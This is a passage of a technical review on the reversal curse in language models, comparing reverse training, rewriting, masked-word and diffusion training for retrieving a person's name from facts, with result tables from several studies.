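is high if the relation holds between $s$ and $o$. Swapping the two people gives the same score with the transposed matrix, since $s^\top M_r\, o = o^\top M_r^\top s$. One matrix can therefore represent a relation and its inverse.

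In the successful models, a probe based on this formula was over 95% accurate in the middle layers, and the transpose of the matrix for "husband" worked for "wife". The failed models had no such structure. Editing a model to give somebody a new spouse also changed related facts in the successful models, but hardly ever in the failed ones. This is good evidence that the structure and the ability to reverse facts occur together, though the probes don't show that one causes the other.

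The training text gave the model much more help than a name-first biography would. Kim and colleagues put all the facts about a family into one document and shuffled its sentences into 1,000 random orders. In one of these documents, Dalton and his sister Colleen appear before their mother, Jamie. Next-token prediction therefore trained the model to produce parents' names after their children's names, even though no sentence stated who the parents were. Everyone in a family also shared a middle and last name, so the name in the question narrowed the answer to ten people. The experiment shows that a model can infer an unstated inverse relation, but not that it can do so when the answer always comes first in the training text.

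Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, tested whether models can infer inverse relations when the order of the names is not reversed. They trained GPT-2-style models on invented families in which some people's relations appeared in only one form, such as "A is the father of B". They then asked "Who is the son of A?", which requires the model to understand that "son" is the inverse of "father", but A still comes before B, as in the training text. Accuracy exceeded 95% under the best conditions but fell below 5% when a model of the same size had to learn far more families.

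Accuracy was much lower when the question gave B and asked for A than when it gave A and asked for B. Relations that mean the same in both directions, such as "friend", showed the same gap, so a failure to understand inverse relations can't be the main cause. For people's jobs, Yihua Zhu and colleagues included both orders in the training text, as in "A's job is chef" and "chef is the job of A". The same kind of model then answered questions almost equally well in both directions.

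## Training on text written backwards

The loss for a name-first biography has no term for predicting the name from the facts. Golovneva and colleagues supply that term without writing anything new, by training the model on every text twice, once as written and once in reverse order. They call this reverse training. With $n$ for Anya Forger's name and $a_1, \dots, a_6$ for her facts, and leaving out the template words, the reversed copy of her biography contributes the loss

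$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rev}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{6} \log p(a_k \mid a_6, \dots, a_{k+1}) \;-\; \log p(n \mid a_6, \dots, a_1).$$

An inverse question depends on the last term. Only the training text changes; the network still predicts every token from the tokens before it.

### Four ways to reverse a sentence

Reverse training cuts a text into pieces and reverses their order, leaving each piece unchanged. The researchers tried four kinds of piece. The table shows each kind applied to a short sentence about Anya, assuming the tokenizer splits "Forger" into "For" and "ger" and keeps the other words whole.

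| Reversal | Training text |
|---|---|
| None | Anya Briar Forger was born in Princeton, NJ. |
| By token | . NJ , Princeton in born was ger For Briar Anya |
| By word | . NJ , Princeton in born was Forger Briar Anya |
| By word, names intact | . Princeton, NJ in born was Anya Briar Forger |
| By random segments | in Princeton, NJ. / was born / Briar Forger / Anya |

To keep names intact, a separate program first finds the names of people, places and organisations, and each name then counts as one piece. For random segments, the researchers cut the text into pieces of random length, from one token up to a chosen maximum, and make new cuts every time the text comes up in training. A special marker, shown here as a slash, separates the pieces. The example cuts Anya's name in two, but with the usual maximum of 25 tokens, a short name stays whole in most copies.

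These versions all state that Anya was born in Princeton, but in a strange word order that a model can recognize from a few words. Golovneva and colleagues therefore describe reversed text as a second language. A model can learn it without starting to write ordinary English backwards, which avoids the problem Hanlin Zhu and colleagues raised, of a model learning to write "tall is John". Models also transfer knowledge from one language to another. If they do so here, a model that has learned to retrieve Anya's name from Princeton in backward English should be able to do it in ordinary English too.

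Language models can learn to predict reversed text, though researchers disagree about how hard it is. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Modeling in Large Language Models*, trained 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 networks on ordinary text and on text with its tokens in reverse order. The loss fell along almost the same curve in both directions when training started from random parameters. When it started from the published Llama-2, which had been trained only on forward text, the loss on reversed text began high and dropped quickly but stayed above the forward loss. Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LEDOM*, trained models of 2 and 7 billion parameters only on reversed text, using 435 billion tokens. These models learned more slowly than matching forward models and ended with a higher loss. About a third of their data was mathematics and code, which may be harder to predict backwards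 than web pages.

### Why names have to stay whole

Golovneva and colleagues first tested transfer between the two languages on the paired symbols that ordinary training could not reverse. Reversing the statement "a12 a64 has a feature b54 b42" with names intact adds "b54 b42 feature a has a12 a64" to the training data. Every pair now appears with its second entity first, but the half used in the test appear that way only in the backward language. The other half also appear that way in ordinary statements, such as "b54 b42 is a feature of a12 a64", from which the model can learn that the two phrasings mean the same thing.

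| Training | Two-word names | Three-word names | Five-word names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Reversed by word | 95.8% | 16.9% | 2.0% |
| Reversed, names intact | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Random segments of up to 2 words | 100.0% | 98.4% | 22.7% |
| Random segments of up to 3 words | 100.0% | 100.0% | 79.2% |
| Random segments of up to 5 words | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

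Reversal by word also puts the second entity before the first, but it turns the name "a12 a64" into "a64 a12". The model learns to produce the name backwards and then has to write it forwards in the answer. Golovneva and colleagues suggest that this conversion is the difficult step, and the steep drop for longer names supports this.

Keeping a name whole helps a great deal but isn't strictly necessary. Reversal in random segments of up to three words always cuts a five-word name, yet accuracy was still 79.2%, far above the 2.0% for reversal by word. Each copy cuts the name in a different place, so every stretch of up to three words appears in its normal order at some point, and the model can apparently reconstruct most names from these pieces.

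### The biographies in reverse

The biographies are a harder test, because the model has to combine several facts and the names belong to people who share first, middle and last names with others. In the mixed runs, 30% of the training tokens came from questions and answers. These are the accuracies on held-out people in bioS, the template dataset:

| Mixed training on bioS | Full name from six facts | Full name from three facts | Last name from six facts |
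|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Reversed by token | 0.0% | 0.0% | 63.7% |
| Reversed by word | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.3% |
| Reversed, names intact | 99.0% | 87.8% | 0.3% |
| Random segments of up to 25 tokens | 99.8% | 80.7% | 1.1% |

When the backward copies keep names intact, the model can find almost everybody from all six facts. With only forward text, it could find nobody, even after training on the same questions about the other half of the population. No ordinary sentence about the held-out people puts their facts before their names, so the model must be using what it learned from the backward copies. It learned how to use that information from the questions about the other half. Given only a birth date, the model still finds practically nobody under any of the four reversals.

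Training on reversed text hardly reduced accuracy in the forward direction, from name to fact. When names were kept intact, the largest drop was from 92.1% to 90.0%, on the company city in bioR, the dataset written by Llama.

Mixed training also did better than pretraining followed by fine-tuning, but by how much depends on the question. When the question gave all six facts and the reversal kept names intact, the difference was 15 points on bioS and less than two on bioR. With three facts, it was usually far larger:

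| Three facts in the question | bioS, fine-tuned | bioS, mixed | bioR, fine-tuned | bioR, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full name, names intact | 23.9% | 87.8% | 23.2% | 78.7% |
| Full name, random segments | 37.6% | 80.7% | 84.2% | 94.9% |
| Last name, reversed by word | 19.3% | 91.1% | 24.3% | 94.4% |

A likely reason is that the reversed biographies name a person only after all six facts, and mixed training also trains the model to name people from three before it has learned a method that needs nearly all of them.

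Random segments on bioR are the exception, at 84.2% with fine-tuning alone. The random cuts may help. If the first segment of a biography contains the name and a fact or two, those facts still follow the name in the reversed copy, so the model has to predict the name from the remaining facts. The cuts change each time, so the facts available for predicting the name change too. This can't be the full explanation, though, because the same should happen in bioS, where the gain was much smaller.

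### The last name without the first

In the first table of biography results, a model trained on text reversed with names kept intact gives Anya's full name, including "Forger", but does little better than guessing when asked only for her last name. A model trained on text reversed word by word gives her last name almost every time but never her full name.

In both cases the model can start only with the part of the name that came first after the facts in training. Write $f$, $m$ and $l$ for the first, middle and last name, and $a$ for the facts. With names intact, the reversed copy trains the model on $p(l \mid a, f, m)$, the probability of "Forger" once "Anya Briar" is already on the page. The question about the last name needs

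$$p(l \mid a) = \sum_{f,\,m} p(f, m \mid a)\; p(l \mid a, f, m).$$

A model that can write the full name has learned both factors on the right-hand side. It also gives one pair of first and middle names a probability near 1, so a single term makes up almost the whole sum. To use that term, the model would have to determine "Anya Briar" internally and then work out what follows, all before writing its first word, which the accuracies suggest it can't do.

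Training also does little to make the model link the facts directly to the last name. There are 160,000 possible combinations of first and middle name for 100,000 people, so a model that memorized only which last names follow which combinations could supply the right last name for up to 74% of the population. The model needs the facts only for the rest, and even then it can also use the first and middle names, such as "Anya Briar".

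Reversing text in random segments sometimes splits a name, so the last name comes first. This may be why last-name accuracy on bioR was 8.6% with random segments and 0.4% when names were kept intact.

Allen-Zhu and Li's forward results on birth dates fit the same pattern. When giving only one part of the date, their models got the month right almost always, the day 82.3% of the time and the year about 20% of the time. The date normally runs in that order, so accuracy falls with the number of tokens that usually come before the answer. Random guessing would get the day right about 4% of the time and the year 0.5% of the time, so the models can skip tokens to some extent, but not reliably.

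Recalling one fact can also depend on recalling another first. In one set of biographies, the employer always came before the company city. Models trained on it did almost perfectly when asked for the employer and then the city, but far worse when asked for the city first. After training on biographies with shuffled sentences, the order of the two answers made little difference, but no version of the biographies shuffles the parts of a date or a name. For questions that ask for only one of those parts, Allen-Zhu and Li suggest training models to predict several tokens at once.

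### Real celebrities and the cost of reading twice

Golovneva and colleagues then used reverse training in ordinary pretraining, on Llama-2-style models with 1.4 billion parameters. Training on every text in both directions doubles the amount of training on the same data, so they compared it with two forward-only baselines. One was trained on two trillion tokens to match the computation, and the other on one trillion to match the data. Finding names in a trillion tokens takes a lot of computation, so for the version with intact names, they preserved names in only 5% of the reversed text and reversed the rest word by word.

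They tested the models on celebrities and their parents, without fine-tuning, and counted a question as correct if any of ten attempts contained the right name. The last column is the average over nine standard benchmarks of reading, reasoning and general knowledge.

| Pretraining | Parent from celebrity | Celebrity from parent | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 trillion tokens, forwards | 3.9% | 3.9% | 49.4 |
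| 1 trillion tokens, forwards | 2.7% | 3.2% | 47.5 |
| 1 trillion, both ways, by token | 3.8% | 3.9% | 48.1 |
| 1 trillion, both ways, 5% with names intact | 3.8% | 10.4% | 47.6 |
| 1 trillion, both ways, random segments | 4.5% | 6.6% | 48.8 |

The version with some intact names found the celebrity more than twice as often as either baseline. Reversal by token didn't improve on the larger baseline, so the small share of text with intact names probably caused the improvement, although there was no model with reversal only by word to confirm this. Accuracy was still rising when training ended.

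These scores are low, and the baselines don't show the reversal curse, since they name parents and celebrities about equally rarely. GPT-4 was much better at naming the parent than the celebrity. A model this small seems to have learned too few celebrities' parents for a gap to appear. The result is good evidence that reversed pretraining text helps with real facts, but it doesn't show that the method closes a gap like GPT-4's.

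With the same computing power, reverse-trained models averaged 0.6 to 1.8 points lower than standard models across nine benchmarks, because they were trained on only half as much distinct text. With the same data, they averaged up to 1.3 points higher. Reverse training is therefore a reasonable use of computing power for a developer who has run out of text, but it slightly lowers performance for one who hasn't. One of the benchmarks, the exam collection MMLU, provides little evidence either way, since every 1.4-billion-parameter model scored close to the 25% expected from guessing.

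### Names, descriptions and the size of the pieces

The fictitious celebrities of Berglund and colleagues allow a cleaner test. Golovneva and colleagues fine-tuned their models on each fact in one order and asked for the other. These are the results for the 1.4-billion-parameter model with two trillion tokens of ordinary pretraining:

| Fine-tuning text | Name from description | Description from name |
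|---|---|---|
| As written only | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| Also reversed, names intact | 85.0% | 5.7% |
| Also in random segments of up to 5 tokens | 52.3% | 10.7% |
| Up to 10 tokens | 85.3% | 33.7% |
| Up to 25 tokens | 96.3% | 70.7% |
| Up to 50 tokens | 89.3% | 67.3% |

Keeping names intact helps the model write names but not descriptions, whose words still come out backwards. Descriptions are longer, so they need longer segments. Segments that are too long seem to reduce accuracy slightly, perhaps because they often contain the whole statement in its original order. With segments of up to 25 tokens, the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 reached 99.0% on names and 70.0% on descriptions, so it was barely better on descriptions than the smaller model.

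As with the symbols and last names, the piece that stays whole has to match the answer. Random segments are therefore more practical for ordinary text, where nobody knows in advance whether a user will want a name, a title or a whole phrase. Using random segments also doesn't require a program to find the names.

### Whether the model learns to reverse facts

Reverse training produces the right answers, and it could do so in two ways. The model might learn that facts can be reversed and apply this to whatever it reads, or it might learn each fact a second time from the reversed copy.

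One of Golovneva and colleagues' additional runs separates the effect of reversed pretraining from that of reversed fine-tuning text. They took the model that had read a trillion tokens in both directions, including about 50 billion reversed tokens with names intact, and fine-tuned it on the fictitious celebrities without any reversed copies. It named 0.0% of them from their descriptions. When the fine-tuning text included reversed copies with names intact, the same model named 78.3%, and a model with no reversed pretraining had reached 85.0%. Reversed pretraining evidently did not teach the model to reverse a new fact, and it still needed a reversed copy of that fact.

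Other retrieval skills do carry over to facts learned later, unlike this one. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, trained two copies of a 410-million-parameter model on the capitals of invented countries. One copy saw only statements such as "The capital of A is B", and the other saw the same facts in five forms, including questions and instructions. Both then learned 1,000 new capitals as plain statements. Given a list entry that begins "Capital of X:", a form neither had practised, the first copy almost never completed it, while the second did so 97.7% of the time. Even practice on wrong capitals helped. A model can thus learn to respond to a way of asking before it learns the fact. But the country comes before the capital in all of these forms, so none of them reverses the direction of retrieval.

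Measurements inside networks support the same conclusion. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared a model's activations just before it completes a fact with those just before it completes the reverse of that fact. The two were far apart, even in models that could answer in both directions. In one type of model, a linear classifier could not distinguish the difference in activations between a fact and its reverse from the difference between two unrelated facts. They conclude that such models store the two directions as separate entries. This is indirect evidence about reverse training, because their models learned the second direction by filling in hidden words rather than from reversed text, and a linear classifier could miss a more complicated link between the entries.

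The translation between the two languages does generalise. For the held-out people, the model can answer an ordinary question using an entry it learned in backward English. That is enough for someone who only wants to look Anya up. But a fact that appears only forwards in training, perhaps in a later round, will be as hard to reverse as before. The data recipe of Ma and colleagues comes closer to teaching a general ability, because it contains no reversed copy of the tested facts, but it worked well only with short names and carefully chosen sentences.

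A model trained only to read backwards should have the opposite weakness. Yin and colleagues report that theirs resolves the reversal curse, but they offer only one example: given "is the author of Harry Potter", the model generates "J.K. Rowling" before it. That fact appears on the web many times in both orders, so the example is weak evidence. The backward model was clearly worse at ordinary factual recall. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 39.1% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, compared with 57.3% for its forward counterpart. Yin and colleagues say this is because text usually names an entity before its attributes. A model has to read in both directions to answer both kinds of question.

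### Rewriting instead of reversing

A developer can also have a language model write the reversed statements in normal English. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues had a model rephrase and reverse each training sentence about the fictitious celebrities, then fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on both the original and new sentences. In a test with one correct name and three wrong ones, accuracy rose from near zero to close to the maximum.

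Accuracy near zero is well below the 25% expected from guessing. The model fine-tuned on the originals always chose names that had followed a description in training, which the tested names never had. Part of the failure in this test was therefore a bias against giving certain names as answers to any question. This bias can't be the main problem in the biographies, because first names there had been the answer for many other people and the models still couldn't supply them.

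In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) tested whether rewriting some of the training text also helps a model with text that hasn't been rewritten. They fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on two sets of facts about categories of things and rewrote only one set. On that set, rewriting improved the reversals that the model couldn't work out any other way. On the other set, the model did no better than with plain fine-tuning. Chaudhry and colleagues think the gain came mostly from rewritten text that contained the test statements themselves.

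They make the same criticism of reverse training, and the celebrity result of 0.0% after reversed pretraining supports it. They also object that such methods scale poorly, because every piece of text needs its own treatment, and that the designer has to know in advance what kind of inference the model will need. The scaling problem is less serious for reverse training than for rewriting, because a simple program can reverse a trillion tokens without interpreting them, though training still has to cover everything twice.

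Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) showed in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* that rewriting on that scale is possible too, by generating a trillion tokens from six million Wikipedia articles. Their method asks a language model to propose ways of studying each document, such as quizzing itself or linking the facts to others, and then to write the study material. They also ran a smaller test with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, using the articles behind a set of obscure factual questions. The model answered 16% correctly after training repeatedly on the original articles, 26% after training on paraphrases, 48% after generated questions and answers, and 66% after the study material. Lin and colleagues report one accuracy for all the questions, without separating those that give a name and ask for a fact from those that give facts and ask for a name. Whether the material also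 helps a model find a person from the facts will depend on how often it puts those facts before the name, which their prompts don't specifically ask for.

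## Models trained to fill in masked words

Reverse training supplies the missing prediction, the name from the facts, by running every text backwards as well. There seems to be a more direct remedy. If the failure comes from reading left to right, a model that sees the words on both sides of a gap should escape it. BERT, a language model from 2018, learned in this way: training hides some of the words in a text, and the model restores them from the words that remain. If $H$ is the set of hidden positions in a biography $x$, the loss is

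$$-\sum_{i \in H} \log p(x^i \mid \text{visible words}).$$

When $H$ covers only Anya Forger's name, the loss trains the model to predict her name from her facts. Next-token prediction on a biography that begins with her name has no such term. One ordinary biography could therefore teach the model to go both from name to facts and from facts to name, without being rewritten.

### A BERT-like model of the biographies

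Allen-Zhu and Li tested a masked model alongside their forward-extraction experiments. They kept the size and tokenizer of their default GPT-2 but let every position attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. In pretraining, each word had a 15% chance of being selected. They replaced 80% of the selected words with a mask marker and 10% with a random token, and left the rest unchanged. The model had to predict the original word in every case. It trained for 150,000 steps, or about a thousand passes through bioS, which was nearly twice as long as GPT-2 trained.

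A model trained to fill in masked words doesn't write an answer from left to right, so the researchers put mask markers after each question, one for every token of the answer. The model had to fill in all of them correctly. The number of markers reveals the answer's length, so failing despite this help is stronger evidence that the model can't retrieve the answer.

On held-out people, the model did well on birth dates and majors but poorly on birth cities, universities, employers and company cities. Varying the biographies didn't remove the problem, and mixed training did only slightly better than pretraining followed by fine-tuning. Results from the query-based probe, which tests whether facts can be read from the activations for a name alone, closely tracked the accuracy on questions, as they had for GPT-2.

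Allen-Zhu and Li explain the pattern by how well the words of an answer predict each other. When training hides "NJ" in Anya's biography, "Princeton" is still visible about 85% of the time, and the model can infer the state from it without using her name. When "Princeton" is hidden, a visible "NJ" narrows the answer to a few cities. The model can therefore predict both words well without linking either one firmly to Anya. A question about her birth city hides both words at once, so the model can't use one to predict the other.

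The parts of a birth date are independent, so "2, 1996" doesn't help the model predict the month, and it has to use other text, most conveniently the name. Many majors are a single word, like Communications, so the model has no other part of the major to predict that word from. This explanation fits the results well, but the researchers inferred it from which facts failed and did not vary the dependence between words directly. They conclude that extraction after this kind of training may be close to impossible unless the fact is a single word or a set of independent words.

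### Whether a forward test settles inverse search

All of these questions gave the name and asked for a fact. Golovneva and colleagues nevertheless cite Allen-Zhu and Li for the claim that BERT-like models do not mitigate the reversal curse. The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that training with 15% of the words masked can fail even in the easy direction, from name to fact, which makes it a poor general replacement for next-token prediction. The failure comes from how the words of an answer depend on each other, not from whether the name or the facts came first.

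By the same reasoning, though, full names should cause trouble. The first, middle and last names are drawn independently, like the parts of a date, but there are so many possible combinations that any two of a person's names nearly identify the third. From the list of names alone, a model could restore a hidden first or middle name for about 88% of people, just as it could restore most last names. An inverse question provides none of the three names, and training selects all three at once with probability $0.15^3$, or three or four times in a thousand passes.

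These figures follow from the design of the dataset, and they suggest a remedy. The model would get far more practice at the right task if training sometimes hid much more than 15% of the text.

### Hiding a different amount each time

Kitouni and colleagues tried this. Their preferred method draws a new masking rate for every text, anywhere from 0 to 100%. If the rate is $r$, training hides all three of Anya's names with probability $r^3$, which averages out at

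$$\int_0^1 r^3\,dr = \frac{1}{4}.$$

That is about 74 times as often as at a fixed 15%. The method also has a neat mathematical property. With suitable weights, its loss equals

$$-\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\sum_{t=1}^{D}\log p\big(x_{\sigma(t)} \mid x_{\sigma(1)},\dots,x_{\sigma(t-1)}\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is a random ordering of the $D$ tokens. It therefore trains the model on every order of prediction, including those that start with the facts and end with the name.

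They tested it on biographies of 10,000 people from the same kind of dataset, using the hardest inverse question, in which the model must give a person's full name from the birth date alone.

| Training from scratch | Birth date from name | Name from birth date |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 100% | 0% |
| Next-token prediction, also reversed by token | 100% | 0% |
| Masking at a fixed rate (best result) | 8% | 8% |
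| Masking at a varying rate | 100% | 68% |
| Prediction in random order | 100% | 72% |

Architecture is unlikely to explain the difference. The varying-rate model had a different architecture from the others, but Kitouni and colleagues also tested the other methods on that architecture and found consistent results. Raising the fixed masking rate to 40% or 85% did not solve the problem. They suggest that fixed rates fail partly because an answer may be longer than the stretch of text usually hidden in training, and partly because a model trained with one proportion of hidden words performs badly with another.

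Reverse training had 0.0% accuracy on the birth-date question. The comparison isn't clean, because Golovneva and colleagues used ten times as many people, which puts more people on each date and lowers the ceiling from about 93% to 52%. But ambiguity can't account for a score of zero, and the masking itself offers a likely reason for the difference. Unlike a reversed biography, masking at a varying rate sometimes leaves only the birthday visible. If the name and the six facts each count as one piece, this happens with probability

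$$\int_0^1 r^6(1-r)\,dr = \frac{1}{56}.$$

In practice it is rarer, because most pieces have several tokens. That may be why the model learned this direction so slowly. Its accuracy on names was still rising after 20,000 steps, long after the forward direction had reached 100%. Kitouni and colleagues also suspect that the useful combinations come up too rarely. Still, this is an advantage over rewriting biographies in a single new order for someone who wants to search from any selection of facts.

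A model trained in every order might learn that order doesn't matter, and then reverse statements that it shouldn't. To check this, the researchers trained models on chains of three symbols, in which A points to B and B points to C, and asked what comes before or after B. The varying-rate model answered both questions correctly 100% of the time. A next-token model trained on chains reversed without being marked as reversed was right only about half the time, and gave the symbol from the wrong side in 44% of cases.

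On real text the gain was much smaller. Kitouni and colleagues built a test from Wikipedia passages, with questions such as where the financier Agostino Magliani was born and who was born in Laurino. Models of about 100 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored as follows:

| Training | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 14% | 4.3% |
| Masking at 15% | 3.4% | 2.7% |
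| Masking at a varying rate | 11% | 7.9% |

In a second version, the training questions could include the opposite question about the same fact. The varying-rate model then reached 66% on forward questions and 46% on backward ones, compared with 28% and 6.2% for next-token prediction. It is evidently good at answering the reverse question once it has learned the fact, and much of the difficulty in the first version comes from extracting the fact from ordinary prose.

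### Diffusion models and the need for rewording

Developers also train text-diffusion models by masking words at a varying rate. These models write by filling in a row of blanks over several steps, so their training has to include texts at every stage of completion. The largest one in these experiments, LLaDA, has 8 billion parameters, so it can be compared with a Llama model of the same size.

Pan, Hahami and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-Inspired Masked Fine-Tuning for Knowledge Injection in Autoregressive LLMs*, fine-tuned both on 100 biographies in the style of bioS, each naming the person only in its first sentence. They trained on the biographies without any questions, either in one wording or with five paraphrases that kept the order of the facts. Then they asked for a fact given the name, and for the full name given three facts.

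| Fine-tuning method | Paraphrases | Fact from name | Name from three facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, next-token | no | 12.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama, next-token | yes | 96.2% | 0.1% |
| LLaDA, diffusion | no | 89.2% | 69.6% |
| LLaDA, diffusion | yes | 99.1% | 85.7% |
| Llama, restoring masked text | no | 97.1% | 59.8% |
| Llama, restoring masked text | yes | 96.5% | 81.6% |

The first two rows match the findings from the small models. LLaDA did well in both directions with a single wording, and paraphrases helped it mainly with names.

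These percentages measure the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the response, so a model that answers only "Anya" gets partial credit. A score of 69.6% therefore doesn't mean that the model found 69.6% of the people. Pan and colleagues also picked the training checkpoint that did best on the test questions. Neither choice could explain the gap between 0.2% and 69.6%, but both make the figures hard to compare with the exact-match results elsewhere. The models also had only a hundred people to search, which is a very small population.

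The last two rows separate the effect of masking from that of the diffusion architecture. Pan and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary Llama with next-token prediction, but put a masked copy of the biography in the prompt and trained the model to write out the original. Each time, they masked a new random share of the tokens, between 5% and 95%. When they replaced the masked copy with random tokens, accuracy fell to the level of ordinary fine-tuning, so varying the prompt was not enough by itself.

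This method is closer to next-token prediction than it looks. If the masked copy hides Anya's name but shows some of her facts, the model reads those facts before it has to write her name for the first time, which is Allen-Zhu and Li's condition for inverse search. The prompt works as a biography that gives the name last, with a different selection of facts in each pass. The method roughly doubles the computation per step because the model processes each text twice.

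In the same comparison, reverse training with names kept intact brought Llama to only 18.0% on facts and 1.1% on names, far below the scores that Golovneva and colleagues reported. Their biography models were also trained on questions about half of the population, and could have learned from these to connect backward English with ordinary questions. Pan and colleagues' models had no such training, which probably explains at least part of the difference.

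The results were similar on 94 Wikipedia articles about events in 2025. Without paraphrases, Llama scored 37.7% forwards and 28.2% backwards, while LLaDA scored 90.8% and 77.8%. Paraphrases that kept the order of the information raised Llama's backward score only to 39.6%, whereas paraphrases that changed the order raised it to 62.8%.

Masking seems to substitute for rewording because it changes the prediction task each time the model trains on the same text. In one pass the model has to restore Anya's employer from her name and major, and in another from her name alone. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reports a related advantage in pretraining. Repeated text remained almost as useful as fresh text for up to 100 passes in diffusion models, compared with about four in next-token models, and the variety of token orders helps explain this. However, diffusion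 models needed more computation before they outperformed next-token models, and the results cover prediction loss and general benchmarks, not the retrieval of particular people.

The masking rate may matter less when fine-tuning a model that was pretrained with many different rates. When Pan and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA on the fictitious celebrities from the reversal-curse experiments, fixed rates of 50% and 75% could work as well as random ones, though other fixed rates did worse. They suggest that LLaDA had already learned to handle every rate during pretraining. Kitouni and colleagues' fixed-rate models had no such pretraining, since they started from random parameters.

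He, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DiffER*, found that diffusion models also suffer from the reversal curse, with accuracy collapsing on direct reversals such as "Whose parent is B?" They name three causes: training masks tokens separately and so breaks up names, the data states facts mostly in one direction, and it contains too few examples of how a relation and its inverse correspond. The BERT-like model had the first of these problems with cities. To address all three, they mask whole names, balance the two directions in the data and train on inverse relations explicitly. The last two remedies change the data as well as the objective, so He and colleagues evidently did not find masking sufficient by itself.

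### From one position to another

The argument that masking supplies the missing prediction is incomplete. Hiding the name in "Anya was born in Princeton" trains the model to fill in a word before "Princeton", but in the reversed question the answer comes after "Princeton". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* examines why training on the first should help with the second.

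It answers the question for a network with one attention layer. The score of "Anya" as the word for a gap is

$$z_{\text{Anya}} = \sum_k \alpha_k\, Y_{\text{Anya},\,x^k},$$

where the sum runs over the words in the text. The attention weight $\alpha_k$ determines how much the gap draws on the $k$-th word, and it depends on position. The number $Y_{\text{Anya},\,\text{Princeton}}$ measures how strongly "Princeton" counts as evidence for "Anya", and it is the same wherever "Princeton" stands. Training on the gap before "Princeton" raises this number, and a question with the gap after "Princeton" can use it, provided that attention still reaches the word.

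The researchers trained such networks from scratch on pairs of letters, such as "d" and "D", placed among zeros that served only to vary the distance between them. The lower-case letter always came first in training, so these networks had less help than most models that have passed a reversal test. When the upper-case letter came first, they filled in the lower-case letter with 34% to 56% accuracy on sequences of 10 to 40 tokens. A one-layer next-token model learned the forward direction almost perfectly but scored 0.00% in reverse at every length.

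If the explanation is right, the way a network represents position should matter, and it did:

| Position method | Reverse accuracy, 10 tokens | Reverse accuracy, 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A learned vector added to each token | 11.5% | 27.8% |
| Rotation of the attention vectors | 43.1% | 55.7% |
| A bias in attention based on distance | 99.8% | 99.5% |

The first method mixes position into the stored evidence, so what the network learns about "D" in one place transfers poorly to another. The other two affect only attention, and the third changes the comparison between the gap and the other word only by a constant. This is good evidence for the mechanism in one-layer networks, because the researchers changed one component and the results changed as the theory predicted. All three versions had at least 97% accuracy in the forward direction.

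The test removes most of what makes the biographies hard, though. Each answer is a single token with a single partner, and there is no relation such as "born in" for the model to invert. Near-perfect transfer could be harmful in ordinary language, where many statements can't be reversed, and the theory does not cover how a model learns which ones can. In LLaDA, the probability of the right name in a reversed parent-child question rose steadily during forward-only fine-tuning but stayed below the forward probability. This is consistent with the one-layer account but does not show that the same mechanism operates in a deep network.

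### One fact or two

A model that can retrieve both Princeton from Anya and Anya from Princeton may store one fact that it can use in both directions, or two separate facts. In the one-layer theory, it stores two separate numbers, $Y_{\text{Anya},\,\text{Princeton}}$ for retrieving Anya and $Y_{\text{Princeton},\,\text{Anya}}$ for retrieving Princeton. Masked training can train both on the same sentence by hiding different words, while next-token prediction trains only the second if Anya comes before Princeton in that sentence.

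Coda-Forno and colleagues looked for evidence in larger networks by comparing BERT-style masking with Pan and colleagues' method of restoring a masked prompt. In each test, the training data stated many facts in both directions but the tested facts in only one.

| Reversal test | BERT-style masking | Restoring a masked prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract symbols, trained from scratch | 100% | 99.5% |
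| Comparisons between nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% |
| Fictitious celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% |

Next-token models scored near 0% on all three. The two columns aren't strictly comparable in the lower two rows, where the first is for a 340-million-parameter BERT and the second for a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The 45.0% is well below the scores of over 80% that Pan and colleagues report for reversing facts about the same celebrities, but they scored answers by word overlap, used other models and divided the facts differently.

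BERT scored 86.4% with 15% masking, the same rate that failed for cities in the biographies. Each celebrity has at least two names, so a fixed rate can work even when the answer is longer than one word. Training ran for 100,000 steps on only a few dozen celebrities, which left many chances for a whole name to be masked, and BERT had already been pretrained on English text.

The clearest evidence comes from restricting which words could be hidden during training. When Coda-Forno and colleagues never hid the first entity of a fact, accuracy on reversed questions fell to 0% in all three tests, even though the model still saw that entity in every example. When they instead never hid the second entity, a BERT-style model had 0% accuracy even at completing the fact in its original order. It had used the second entity to restore other words but had never learned to produce it.

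So each direction needs its own training signal, as two separate entries would. When a sentence contained the second entity, the successful models did not fill in the first if that would have made the sentence false, so the entries are more than loose associations between two words.

Coda-Forno and colleagues also found that a model's activations for a fact and for its reverse are far apart, but this evidence is weaker than it seems. The model is about to output "Princeton" in one case and "Anya" in the other, so its activations would probably differ even if both answers came from a single record.

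Their test with a linear classifier avoids part of this difficulty, because it looks for a common step from any fact's activations to those of its reverse. In models trained on masked prompts, the classifier couldn't tell that step from the step to an unrelated fact. In BERT-style models, the classifier mainly confused the step to the reverse with the step to another fact about the same entity, which suggests that these models group facts by entity to some degree. The paper concludes from its distance measurements that the masked-prompt models do this more strongly, which is inconsistent with the classifier results.

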